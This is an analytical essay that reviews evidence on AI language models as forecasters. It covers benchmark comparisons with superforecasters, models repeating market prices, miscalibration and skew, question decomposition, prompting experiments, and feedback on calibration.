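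FutureEval avoids most of this problem because its professionals answer current questions and can talk to each other. *Not So Fast* even cites Metaculus's contests as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin". The results available in July supported this, but Metaculus has since reported two seasons in which the lead was too small to distinguish from zero. Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is stronger, because FutureEval's questions all resolve within months, and companies and governments often need forecasts about situations with less data and longer horizons.

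The benchmark may also put models at a disadvantage. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* points out that it compares a single model with the median of many superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

A more serious possibility is that AI systems do well on market questions by repeating the price they see. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus calculated that submitting the price shown would have earned an index of 70.9 in August. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than this method would have. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 when they didn't see the price and 68.1 when they did, so most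 of their performance on market questions came from the price.

Cassi scored 5.7 points higher than the price would have earned, so copying the price can't explain its score. Even a fresh price looked up on the day the forecast was due would have earned only 72.3. The superforecasters saw prices too, so access to them was not an advantage for the AI systems alone. But the evidence that anyone beats the price is weaker than it looks, because no entry clearly did so once Dominus allowed for having run 527 tests. Dominus argues, unconvincingly, that Cassi's result deserves more credit because the institute had already singled the system out. The institute did so because Cassi led the table, and much of the data is probably the same.

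A direct measure of how much information a forecast adds to the market price would be useful, but the one *Beyond Brier* tested on 25 ForecastBench rounds was too noisy to rank forecasters. When the paper split the questions into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

The Financial Times tested an AI system on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, and it did about as well as the market, according to Good Judgment's account of the test. The system's explanation for one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An assistant that copies market forecasts may be accurate on interest rates but much less accurate on whether a particular drug trial will succeed, where there is often no market to consult.

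Leakage is a problem for claims of human-level accuracy that rest on backtests, as Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid it because forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome. One check for leakage is to compare forecasts made with news collected before the outcome to forecasts made with news collected afterwards through a date filter. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 334 Metaculus questions with filtered news and 130 with news saved on the day each question opened. The models' scores on the two sets did not differ significantly.

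This is evidence against large leaks but not small ones. Judging by the study's standard errors, leakage could have improved Brier scores by 0.03 without showing up clearly. That is more than the gap between the best model, OpenAI's o3 at 0.135, and GPT-4.1 at 0.154.

### Overconfidence and hedging

The FutureEval results limit how miscalibrated the best bots can be. Suppose the professionals give 90% to events that happen 90% of the time. Bots that gave those events 99% would score about 14 points per question lower than the professionals on average, and bots that gave them 70% would score about 12 points lower. The two teams scored within two points of each other in both 2026 seasons, so the bot team's probabilities can't have been this far off overall unless the professionals were similarly miscalibrated or the bots had better information.

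Older models were overconfident. Lu notes that models of the GPT-3 generation scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% because they tended to give very high or very low probabilities. In Lu's test, GPT-4o mini from July 2024 had a Brier score of 0.274. Hedging alone can't produce an expected score above 0.25, because a forecaster who only hedges still gives the likelier outcome at least 50%. The model was therefore probably overconfident or biased towards one answer, although the excess over 0.25 is less than two standard errors and could be luck.

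The evidence for hedging comes from newer systems. The AIA Forecaster, a 2025 system that combines several model runs, includes a correction for hedging because its developers found enough of it to need one. Good Judgment gives the example of the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, where superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut while the Financial Times's AI system dipped below 90% before converging. The Fed did cut rates, but one event can't show that 90% was too low, and people in the earlier tournament were often wrong when they claimed certainty.

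The spring 2026 FutureEval results may show the same caution. The professionals did better on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the averages were close. Less confident forecasts would produce this pattern. If the professionals say 95% and the bots say 90%, the bots lose 5 points when the event happens and gain 69 when it doesn't. The two sides break even if such events happen 93% of the time, in which case the bots would be slightly underconfident and the professionals slightly overconfident. Caution is only one possible explanation, since the bots also did better than the professionals on numeric questions, which may account for some of their large wins.

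Some results don't show whether a model is too cautious or too confident. ForecastBench's baseline models without prices had an index of 51.5, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.235. A model could get that score by saying almost 50% every time or by making bold forecasts that are often wrong.

### A lean towards the event in the question

*OptimismBench* has the broadest comparison of how models lean. It describes 60 invented situations, such as a student taking an exam, and asks each model separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. The paper defines the skew as

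skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and calls a positive skew optimism. The models with a positive skew included GPT-5.4 at +10.0, Gemini Pro 3.1 at +4.2 and GLM-4.7-flash at +16.6. The two with a negative skew were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

The skew is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so "optimism" is a misleading name for it. Suppose success and failure are equally likely. An optimist who says 70% for success and 30% for failure has a skew of zero, while a model that says 55% for each has a skew of +10, although it treats good and bad outcomes alike. A positive skew therefore means that a model leans towards yes, giving too much probability to whichever event the question names. The two Claude models lean towards no.

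Untrained people in the tournament also leaned towards yes. The situations in *OptimismBench* are invented and have no outcomes, so the benchmark can't measure how much the models' lean harms real forecasts. If GPT-5.4's skew is split evenly between the two questions, each probability is 5 points too high, which adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score. The error matters more when a decision depends on whether a probability is above or below a threshold.

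The skew seems to depend partly on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Post-training moved the skew from −3.1 to +12.2 in Llama-3.1-70B, though the model gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training. In Qwen3-14B, it moved the skew from +16.1 to −0.1. Post-training raised the skew in every Llama model in the comparison and lowered it in every Qwen model, so the direction of the effect depends on the developer's methods.

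Warning a model about its bias may not be enough to remove it. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, but its estimates were still skewed in the same direction. The test covered only one model and one warning, and the warning was about optimism, which is not quite what the skew measures.

### Inconsistent estimates

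Developers of forecasting bots often assume that a model's estimates will vary from run to run. Metaculus's simple bots usually forecast each question five times and combine the results, and Lu did the same. This practice doesn't show how much the runs differ, and a bot team's score shows even less because the median has already removed some of the noise.

*OptimismBench* provides more direct evidence of inconsistency. It gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 96 items in which evidence pointing one way should have steadily raised or lowered the probability. Depending on the model, the probability moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. Random variation between runs or a consistent misreading of the evidence could cause this. A constant bias couldn't, because it would shift the estimates before and after the new evidence by the same amount.

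Models can also be very sensitive to a single sentence. One favourable detail, such as a founder's ten years of experience in the industry, raised estimates from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. Some change is justified, because experience is relevant to whether a company succeeds, but without real outcomes we can't tell whether 15 points is too much. This sensitivity means that two runs of an assistant could give quite different estimates just because their searches found different articles.

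### How the fault changes with the question and prompt

The same model can make different calibration errors depending on how its estimates are obtained. In the Prophet Arena comparison, for example, GPT-5 was much worse calibrated when the team counted its yes answers than when the team asked it for a probability. Someone who saw only the counts might try to correct for overconfidence that wasn't present in the stated probabilities.

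Lu gave models the same news articles with two different prompts. One asked directly for a forecast, and the other asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened. The Brier score of o3's median forecasts worsened from 0.135 with the direct request to 0.199 with the script. GPT-4.1 worsened less, from 0.154 to 0.184, and was the best model with the script. Qwen3-235B improved slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. A ranking of models can therefore depend on the prompt, though we can't tell from these scores whether the script made o3 more overconfident or only noisier.

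Performance also varies with the type of question. In spring 2026 the bot team scored −2.5 against the professionals on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric ones, although there were only 9 multiple-choice and 27 numeric questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought models had improved since then but were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions.

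People and models seem to err in the same direction on at least one subject, the speed of AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such event is weak evidence that the forecasts were faulty, and some experts dispute that there is a pattern. If the pattern is real, combining human and model forecasts would not remove the error.

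Studies often find that models are overconfident about whether their own answers are right, so the probabilities they give for those answers may need a different correction from their probabilities for events. In the same report, an assistant could hedge about whether a company will go bankrupt and be overconfident that it has read the company's accounts correctly.

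## Breaking questions into parts and starting from base rates

The training course in the human tournament taught people to start from base rates and to use decision trees to split questions into parts. A language model can do both in seconds, so these are among the easiest techniques to adopt. But splitting a question can make an estimate worse, depending on the errors in the parts and how they combine.

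Decomposition means estimating the parts of a question separately and combining them by an explicit rule. To forecast whether a merger will go through, for example, a model can estimate the chance that shareholders approve it and the chance that regulators then allow it, and multiply the two. A reader can then check the arithmetic or replace an estimate that looks wrong. A model that writes three paragraphs about the merger and then gives it a 65% chance has not decomposed the question, because no rule connects the paragraphs to the number.

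### Four forms of decomposition

The simplest way to break a question into parts is a Fermi estimate, which multiplies factors together to estimate a quantity. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked students how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Some students guessed directly. Others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, the packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour. Dividing the population by the family size and multiplying by the remaining figures gives an estimate of the total.

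A probability can also be an average over scenarios. If exactly one of the scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on will happen, then

P(event) = P(S₁) × P(event if S₁) + P(S₂) × P(event if S₂) + …

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of going bankrupt if interest rates rise, 20% if they stay the same and 10% if they fall, and these scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The overall chance of bankruptcy is 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 24%.

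When an event needs several things to happen, its probability is a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B).

For example, a drug might have a 60% chance of succeeding in its trial, an 80% chance of approval if the trial succeeds, and a 75% chance of reaching pharmacies this year if it is approved. The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 36%.

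A forecaster can also start from a base rate and add evidence step by step. On the log odds scale,

log odds of estimate = log odds of base rate + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + …

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

### How errors combine

Suppose a direct guess at a quantity is typically off by a factor of 10, and a forecaster can instead multiply three factors that are each typically off by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. If the errors all point the same way, the product is off by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is barely better than the direct guess. In general, for n factors that are each off by a factor of f,

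combined error = f^√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on a log scale. A correlation of 0.5 gives a combined error of about 5.5 in this example.

If the errors all point the same way, a three-part decomposition becomes less accurate than a direct estimate that is off by a factor of 10 once each part is off by a factor of 2.2, because 2.2³ is more than 10. If the errors are independent, each part can be off by a factor of as much as 3.7 before that happens. More parts also add more error. Ten independent parts, each off by a factor of 2, combine to an error of about a factor of 9, so adding parts is only worthwhile if the extra parts are much easier to estimate.

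Averaging over scenarios is safer because it can't magnify errors in this way. If each of the three bankruptcy estimates is 10 percentage points too high, the overall estimate is also 10 points too high. If the three errors are independent, the overall error is typically about 6 points. Errors in the scenario probabilities also matter, mostly when the estimates differ widely between scenarios. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses how many scenarios to use, which depends on how informative the split is and how precisely people can estimate each case.

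Chains of conditions can go wrong in several ways:

- **Omitted paths.** The 36% in the drug example covers one route. If there is a 15% chance that the drug reaches pharmacies some other way when this route fails, the total is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.15 = 46%.
- **Omitted steps.** If the company also needs to build a factory in time, and has a 70% chance of doing so, the 36% should be 25%.
- **Unconditional estimates.** If regulators never approve a drug after a failed trial, its overall chance of approval is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Someone who puts 48% into the chain instead of 80% counts the risk of failure twice and gets 22%.
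- **Hedging at each step.** Five steps with a 95% chance each give 77%. If a cautious model says 85% for each, the result is 44%.

Hedging is a particular concern for models, since a little caution at each step can make a likely event look unlikely. Three of these errors make the final probability too low, as critics say multiplying conditions reliably does, but forgetting a step makes it too high.

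A common error when adding evidence to a base rate is counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier log odds example, two pieces of evidence raised an estimate from 20% to 50% and then to 80%. If the second piece is a news story that only repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 50%. An AI research assistant that reads ten articles based on one press release could easily make this mistake.

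### Experiments with people

Armstrong and colleagues tested the first form on 151 students, randomly splitting each class between direct and decomposed questions. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. These are the median errors for the two groups that answered all five questions:

| Question | Direct, with prizes | In parts, with prizes | Direct, no prizes | In parts, no prizes |
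|---|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| High school dropouts | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Polaroid colour film | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 18.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Postcards in a radio contest | 831.3 | 147.8 | 351.0 | 184.7 |

Another group answered three of the questions, and decomposition cut its error on tobacco from a factor of 103 to a factor of 2.1. Students who broke questions into parts did worse in one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. The gains were largest on the questions that students knew least about, although their answers about the postcards were still off by a factor of more than 100 even with decomposition.

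The researchers had written the parts themselves, which probably helped. In a small side test, 11 students who split two questions on their own did worse than 11 who received ready-made parts. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it would matter for AI research assistants, which usually have to split questions themselves.

MacGregor and Armstrong (*Judgmental Decomposition*, 1994) argued that decomposition, or breaking an estimate into parts, should help only with numbers that are both extreme and uncertain, because people have little feel for very large numbers. They tested this on 280 people and ten questions. Six of the answers were above three million. Decomposition reduced the error on five of these six, and three of these reductions were statistically significant. For the number of car accidents in the US each year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor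 of 1.9.

The other four answers were 4,004 or less, and decomposition made three of those estimates worse. For annual Argentine immigration to the US, the typical error rose from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. People were as uncertain about the parts as about the total, and the median estimate of one part, the US population, was off by a factor of two. An assistant with a search tool would look up the population, so it should avoid some of these failures, but it would probably look up many of the direct answers too.

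Decomposition also made people slightly less overconfident. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those who broke the questions into parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Their gap was 4.4 percentage points smaller because they were less confident, even though slightly fewer of their answers were close.

In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions for quantities from almanacs, either directly or by breaking each quantity into parts. Either the researchers or the participants chose the parts. Neither kind of decomposition significantly changed accuracy or calibration. Direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed estimates too high. Slightly overestimating each part would produce the high estimates, because the errors multiply.

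The people in that study received the correct US population and, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, found the parts easier to estimate than the whole. So splitting a question into parts that seem easier doesn't guarantee a better answer. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in unfamiliar units. It also describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors.

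This evidence is more relevant to an assistant estimating the size of a market than to one forecasting an event. If the right probability is 30%, no estimate can be too high by more than a factor of 3.3, so there are no enormous errors for decomposition to remove. Rare events are an exception. MacGregor and Armstrong put the chance that an American will die of botulism next year at about one in 100 million, and a direct guess could be off by a factor of thousands.

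There is less evidence on whether decomposing probabilities helps people. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions either directly or by estimating conditional probabilities based on a related event. The decomposed answers were more accurate, and they were more consistent when the students repeated the questions. But these questions had known answers, and forecasters often have to guess which conditions are relevant.

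*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an online review, found almost no evidence that multiplying conditional probabilities improves forecasts. It quotes a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. Most of the successes they list involve time series, for example estimating trend and seasonal variation separately. They also note that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgements tire people. The first problem can also affect AI models, though they don't get tired.

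### Thirty-eight prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions drawn from human forecasting and other research improve a model's forecasts. The team included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had led the Good Judgment Project. The researchers gave 38 prompts to four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the control prompt they only requested a probability, and in each of the other 37 they added or changed an instruction.

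The test used 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models received no news and could not search. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score; negative numbers are improvements. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23.

| Instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
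| Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | 42.7% | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | −0.011 |
| Split the forecast into time periods | 43.7% | −0.008 |
| Combine several classes of similar events | 44.3% | −0.004 |
| "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | 45.3% | −0.001 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 45.8% | 0.000 |
| Estimate key events and combine them | 46.0% | +0.007 |
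| Make a Fermi estimate | 45.6% | +0.008 |
| Update a prior by Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only two of the 37 prompts had a statistically significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. One was the Bayesian prompt. The other, which told the models to propose five answers, evaluate them and select the best, worsened the score by 0.033.

The evidence for the two base-rate prompts, at the top of the table, is weak but not negligible. If the prompts did nothing, chance would produce effects at least this large about 1% and 4% of the time. Among 37 useless prompts, however, about two should fall below 5% by luck. After correction for this, the p-values are 0.13 and 0.25. (The paper's final column gives 0.77 for both, apparently because it applies the correction twice.)

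A simpler analysis in the same paper found gains of 0.019 and 0.016 for these prompts, and both remained significant after correction. But it did not account for all four models answering the same questions, and this omission tends to make results look more certain than they are. The gains in the main analysis are nearly as large as the roughly 0.015 that people working alone gained from the training course, so the study was probably too small to rule out a benefit of that size.

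The prompts that worked best also tended to lower the average forecast, which was 45.3% for the control prompt. Part of their benefit may come from correcting a tendency to forecast too high. If 35% of the questions resolved to yes, lowering every forecast by 2.6 points would improve the Brier score by about 0.005, a third of the gain from the best prompt. Adjusting the final number could produce the same improvement without any reasoning about base rates.

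Asking the models to break questions into parts did not help, though the slightly worse results could be due to chance. Many of the questions had no natural parts. For example, a model can't usefully split the question of whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December into a chain of events. The models also had to choose the parts, estimate them and do the arithmetic in a single answer, without evidence from a search. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how well decomposition would work for an assistant that researches each part separately and multiplies the estimates with a calculator.

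Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian prompt failed because the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. The prompt told them to update on each new piece of information, but they had none, so they could only reuse what they remembered, which could easily lead to counting the same evidence twice. Consistent with that, their forecasts were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50% with the Bayesian prompt, compared with 13.4 with the control prompt.

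In a second experiment on the same questions, the researchers tested 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. Some prompts combined instructions that had looked promising, while others came from published studies or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators. None of the prompts significantly improved forecasts in the main analysis, and the researchers reported largely the same effects for the reasoning models.

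The base-rate gains also shrank. Combining the two base-rate instructions improved the score by only 0.004, and combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning had no effect. A much longer superforecaster prompt that listed forecasting principles improved it by 0.002. These results make it more likely that the earlier gains were partly luck.

One prompt significantly worsened the score, by 0.023, even though experienced human forecasters had written it. It told the model to give initial odds, think of two or three related statements, estimate new odds if each statement were true, and then give final odds. This decomposition is incomplete because averaging over whether a statement is true also requires the probability that it is true and the odds if it is false. The prompt asked for neither, so the model had no rule for combining its conditional estimates.

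### A forecaster that keeps a running summary

These models date from 2024 and could not look anything up. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested newer models that could search, with a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. It takes up to ten steps per question. At each step the model chooses an action, such as a web search, and updates a short written summary that contains:

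- a probability
- a confidence level (low, medium or high)
- the main evidence for and against
- questions still to investigate.

The name is a little misleading, as Murphy acknowledges. The model writes a new probability after seeing each result but doesn't calculate it with Bayes' rule. So by the strict definition, the method is closer to organised reasoning aloud than to decomposition.

In one example, the model had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America" before July 2025. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run, the model's estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate rose to 65% when the model found the executive order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. After several inconclusive searches, the model decided that the site's maps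 were fixed images that take years to update, and submitted 28%. The site did not make the change in time.

The fall to 5% illustrates a common problem: forecasters are told to start from a base rate but not which reference class to use. Most attempts to rename a sea may fail, but websites may often adopt a name that a government has already made official, so the two classes give very different starting points. The other four runs overlooked the point about fixed images, and the average forecast across all five was 57%.

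Murphy measured what the summary adds by running the same search loop with and without it on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025. Half were market questions, for which the models received the market price. Murphy averaged five runs per question and applied no recalibration. The scores below are 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better.

| Model | Market questions, no summary | Market questions, with summary | Overall change (95% interval) |
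|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

The summary clearly helped the two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4. Almost all the gain came from market questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score fell from 0.045 to 0.025 on market questions, but only from 0.149 to 0.143 on dataset questions.

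Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 81.5 on the market questions. Without the summary, all three models did worse, so their own research led them to forecasts less accurate than the price. The summary may have helped the Gemini models by stopping them from moving too far from the price after a striking search result. If so, the benefit could be smaller on questions without a market.

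Murphy doesn't know why the summary helped only some models, but found that it made the Gemini models' forecasts steadier. On market questions, the typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A spread of 9.4 points adds about 0.009 to the Brier score of a single run, but less than 0.002 to the score of a forecast averaged over five runs. The summary improved the score by 0.020, so steadier runs probably explain only part of the gain. The summary may also have led the models to write better search queries, but the experiment could not test this.

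Murphy also left out results for another model, Kimi K2.5, because its large gain was misleading. Without the summary, Kimi submitted a forecast on only 6% of market questions, and each failed run counted as a forecast of 50%. With the summary, it submitted one on 82% of them, and the system could use its latest probability when it failed to submit. A running estimate protects an assistant that may run out of time, but that benefit is separate from better judgement.

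Since this was a backtest, leakage could have improved the scores. In one round, a second model flagged 1.5% of the search results that had passed the date filters, and 14 of the 76 questions that involved web searches had at least one flagged result. Both versions used the same filters, so leakage is a bigger worry for the absolute scores than for the comparison between the two versions.

In a smaller test, Murphy deleted the older search results at each step, so the model kept only its summary and the newest result. The score rose by 2.4 points (95% interval −0.2 to 4.4). Deleting older results may help, perhaps because long transcripts distract the model, but the test was too small to be sure.

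Giving this system base rates had a negligible effect. For dataset questions, Murphy calculated how often similar questions had resolved to yes, such as 42% for one source of economic data and 58% for share prices. Submitting these rates alone as forecasts scored 58.3, compared with 62.7 for the full system. Murphy thinks base rates added little because the system finds better data by searching. They may therefore be most useful to a model that can't search.

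The summary's list of open questions is a way of generating sub-questions. But Murphy added or removed the whole summary at once, so the experiment can't show what the list contributed. Cassi's ForecastBench ranking doesn't isolate the effect of sub-questions either, because they are only one part of its system. A fair test would keep the model, the number of searches and the method of combining runs the same, and change only whether the model writes sub-questions first.

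### Using Bayes' rule explicitly

Murphy also tested a stricter version, in which a formula calculates the probability:

log odds of estimate = log odds of starting point + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

The system started from the market price, or from 50% if there was none. Each λ is the log likelihood ratio for one search result. To estimate it, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. The system added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, then took the log of their ratio.

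The multiplier α reduces the weight of evidence that overlaps. Suppose the starting point is 20% and a search result gets ratings of 8 and 3, so λ is log(8.5/3.5) = 0.89. The estimate rises to 38% with α = 1, but only to 25% with α = 0.35, which worked best in the strongest version.

Murphy compared several versions on 80 questions, using the same search results for each:

| Method | Score | Equivalent Brier score |
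|---|---|---|
| Starting point only | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Best version of the formula | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Model's own running estimate | 70.4 | 0.088 |

The formula improved on the starting point but did clearly worse than letting the model write its own probability. Murphy had given the formula an advantage by choosing the best α for each version on the same questions used to score it. However, the formula may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because Flash supplied the ratings, whereas most of Murphy's experiments used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as the forecaster.

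Double counting seems to be a large part of the problem. When Flash rated each search result without seeing the earlier evidence, the best α was only 0.05, so the formula worked best when it almost ignored the evidence. The best version gave Flash short summaries of the earlier results and the model's notes on the evidence so far. Asking Flash directly for a log likelihood ratio was worse in every case, because the answers were too large and often pointed in the wrong direction.

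Bayes' rule gives the right answer if the likelihood ratios are right, but these models seem to be better at judging a body of evidence as a whole than at putting a number on each piece. Asking an assistant to show its reasoning as a list of likelihood ratios may therefore produce an estimate that is easier to check but less accurate.

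## Feedback on past forecasts

Forecasters use base rates and decomposition to make a forecast, and feedback to adjust later ones once they know what happened. The tournament experiments can't show how much feedback helps, because every group received scores. Smaller experiments suggest that it can quickly reduce people's overconfidence but does less to improve their discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Developers can also give language models a more powerful kind of feedback by using outcomes to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

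### Experiments with people

Outcome feedback is the result of a single forecast, for example that a drug given a 70% chance of success failed its trial. Calibration feedback is a forecaster's hit rates, for example that only 58 of the 100 events they gave a 70% chance happened. Task feedback is information about the subject, such as which kinds of drug tend to fail. Calibration feedback contains no information about which events will happen, so it should improve calibration but not discrimination.

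Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions. After each session, the researchers spent five to ten minutes reviewing each person's scores and calibration graph with them. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had much the same result, though the researchers trained only 24 people across the two experiments.

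The gains carried over only partly to new tasks. Participants improved modestly on several related kinds of probability estimate and not at all on two others. About a third already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training, so they had little to learn from it.

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, tested feedback on people's forecasts of football games, with 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Calibration feedback improved forecasters' calibration but not their discrimination, which is their ability to tell winners from losers. Another group received feedback on their discrimination and did not improve on any measure.

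Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared calibration feedback with task feedback. They showed 84 students slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Between two sets of 100 slides, one group discussed their calibration graphs with a researcher, another attended a half-hour art history lecture, and a third did an unrelated task.

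| Feedback | Brier score, hard slides | Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | Brier score, easy slides | Overconfidence, easy slides (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 to 0.273 | 18.8 to 16.8 | 0.175 to 0.153 | 4.9 to 2.3 |
| Calibration | 0.293 to 0.259 | 18.8 to 10.6 | 0.187 to 0.176 | 4.2 to −2.2 |
| Task | 0.287 to 0.233 | 17.6 to 18.4 | 0.177 to 0.152 | 4.1 to 11.2 |

Calibration feedback nearly halved people's overconfidence on the hard slides but made them slightly underconfident on the easy ones. They seem to have learned to be less sure in general rather than to judge when they were likely to be wrong.

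The lecture improved discrimination but made people more overconfident on the easy slides. It raised their confidence by about 15 points on both sets, while their share of correct answers rose by 14 points on the hard slides and 7 on the easy ones. Even so, the lecture produced the best Brier scores on the hard slides, so a forecaster who can get only one kind of feedback may do better with feedback that teaches the subject.

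Outcome feedback can help too. In a stock-price experiment by Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), calibration improved with every kind of feedback, including simple outcomes. Forecasting skill improved only when people received detailed calibration information or saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts.

Most of these experiments used brief training. *Developing expert political judgment*, which covers the training in the Good Judgment Project, criticises earlier studies for relying on poorly motivated students and rarely checking whether gains lasted. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice followed 153 business students through 11 weeks of college football forecasts. Less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy, but the study was exploratory and relied on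 statistical matching to compare the students.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who learn from feedback. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Two field studies in the 1980s found that calibration feedback helped weather forecasters. But weather forecasters have other advantages, including good data and years of practice on the same kind of question. Someone who forecasts a merger one week and an election the next can't expect to learn as quickly.

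### How many outcomes it takes

Chance makes hit rates unreliable when there are few forecasts. If events are independent and each has a 70% chance of happening, the standard error of the hit rate over n forecasts is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). For 100 forecasts this is 4.6 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see a hit rate from 61% to 79%. The standard error is 14.5 points for ten forecasts, and reducing it to one point takes 2,100 forecasts.

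Large errors show up quickly, which may be why one session was enough in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment. With 200 answers, the standard error of the overall hit rate is only about three points. Small errors take many more forecasts to detect. Untrained people working alone in the tournament were overconfident by 4.3 points, a gap that would reach two standard errors only after about 500 independent forecasts. The calibration study covered only 344 questions, so it's not surprising that people with three years' experience were no better calibrated than people with one.

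Related questions make the problem worse. Twenty forecasts about the same election may all turn out wrong for the same reason, so they provide much less information than twenty forecasts about unrelated events.

### A track record in the prompt

A language model can answer thousands of resolved questions in a day, so it can build a large record much faster than a person. But a model normally has no access to its earlier forecasts. The simplest way to provide feedback is to put the record in the prompt, for example by stating that only 68% of the events the model gave an 80% chance have happened.

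A model shown a record of its past forecasts has to estimate the forecast it would have made without the record and then adjust it. A formula applied to the finished forecast can make the same correction more predictably. The record could be more useful if it also showed which topics the errors occur in, such as overconfidence about court cases but not about elections, though each topic would then need enough past forecasts to show a pattern.

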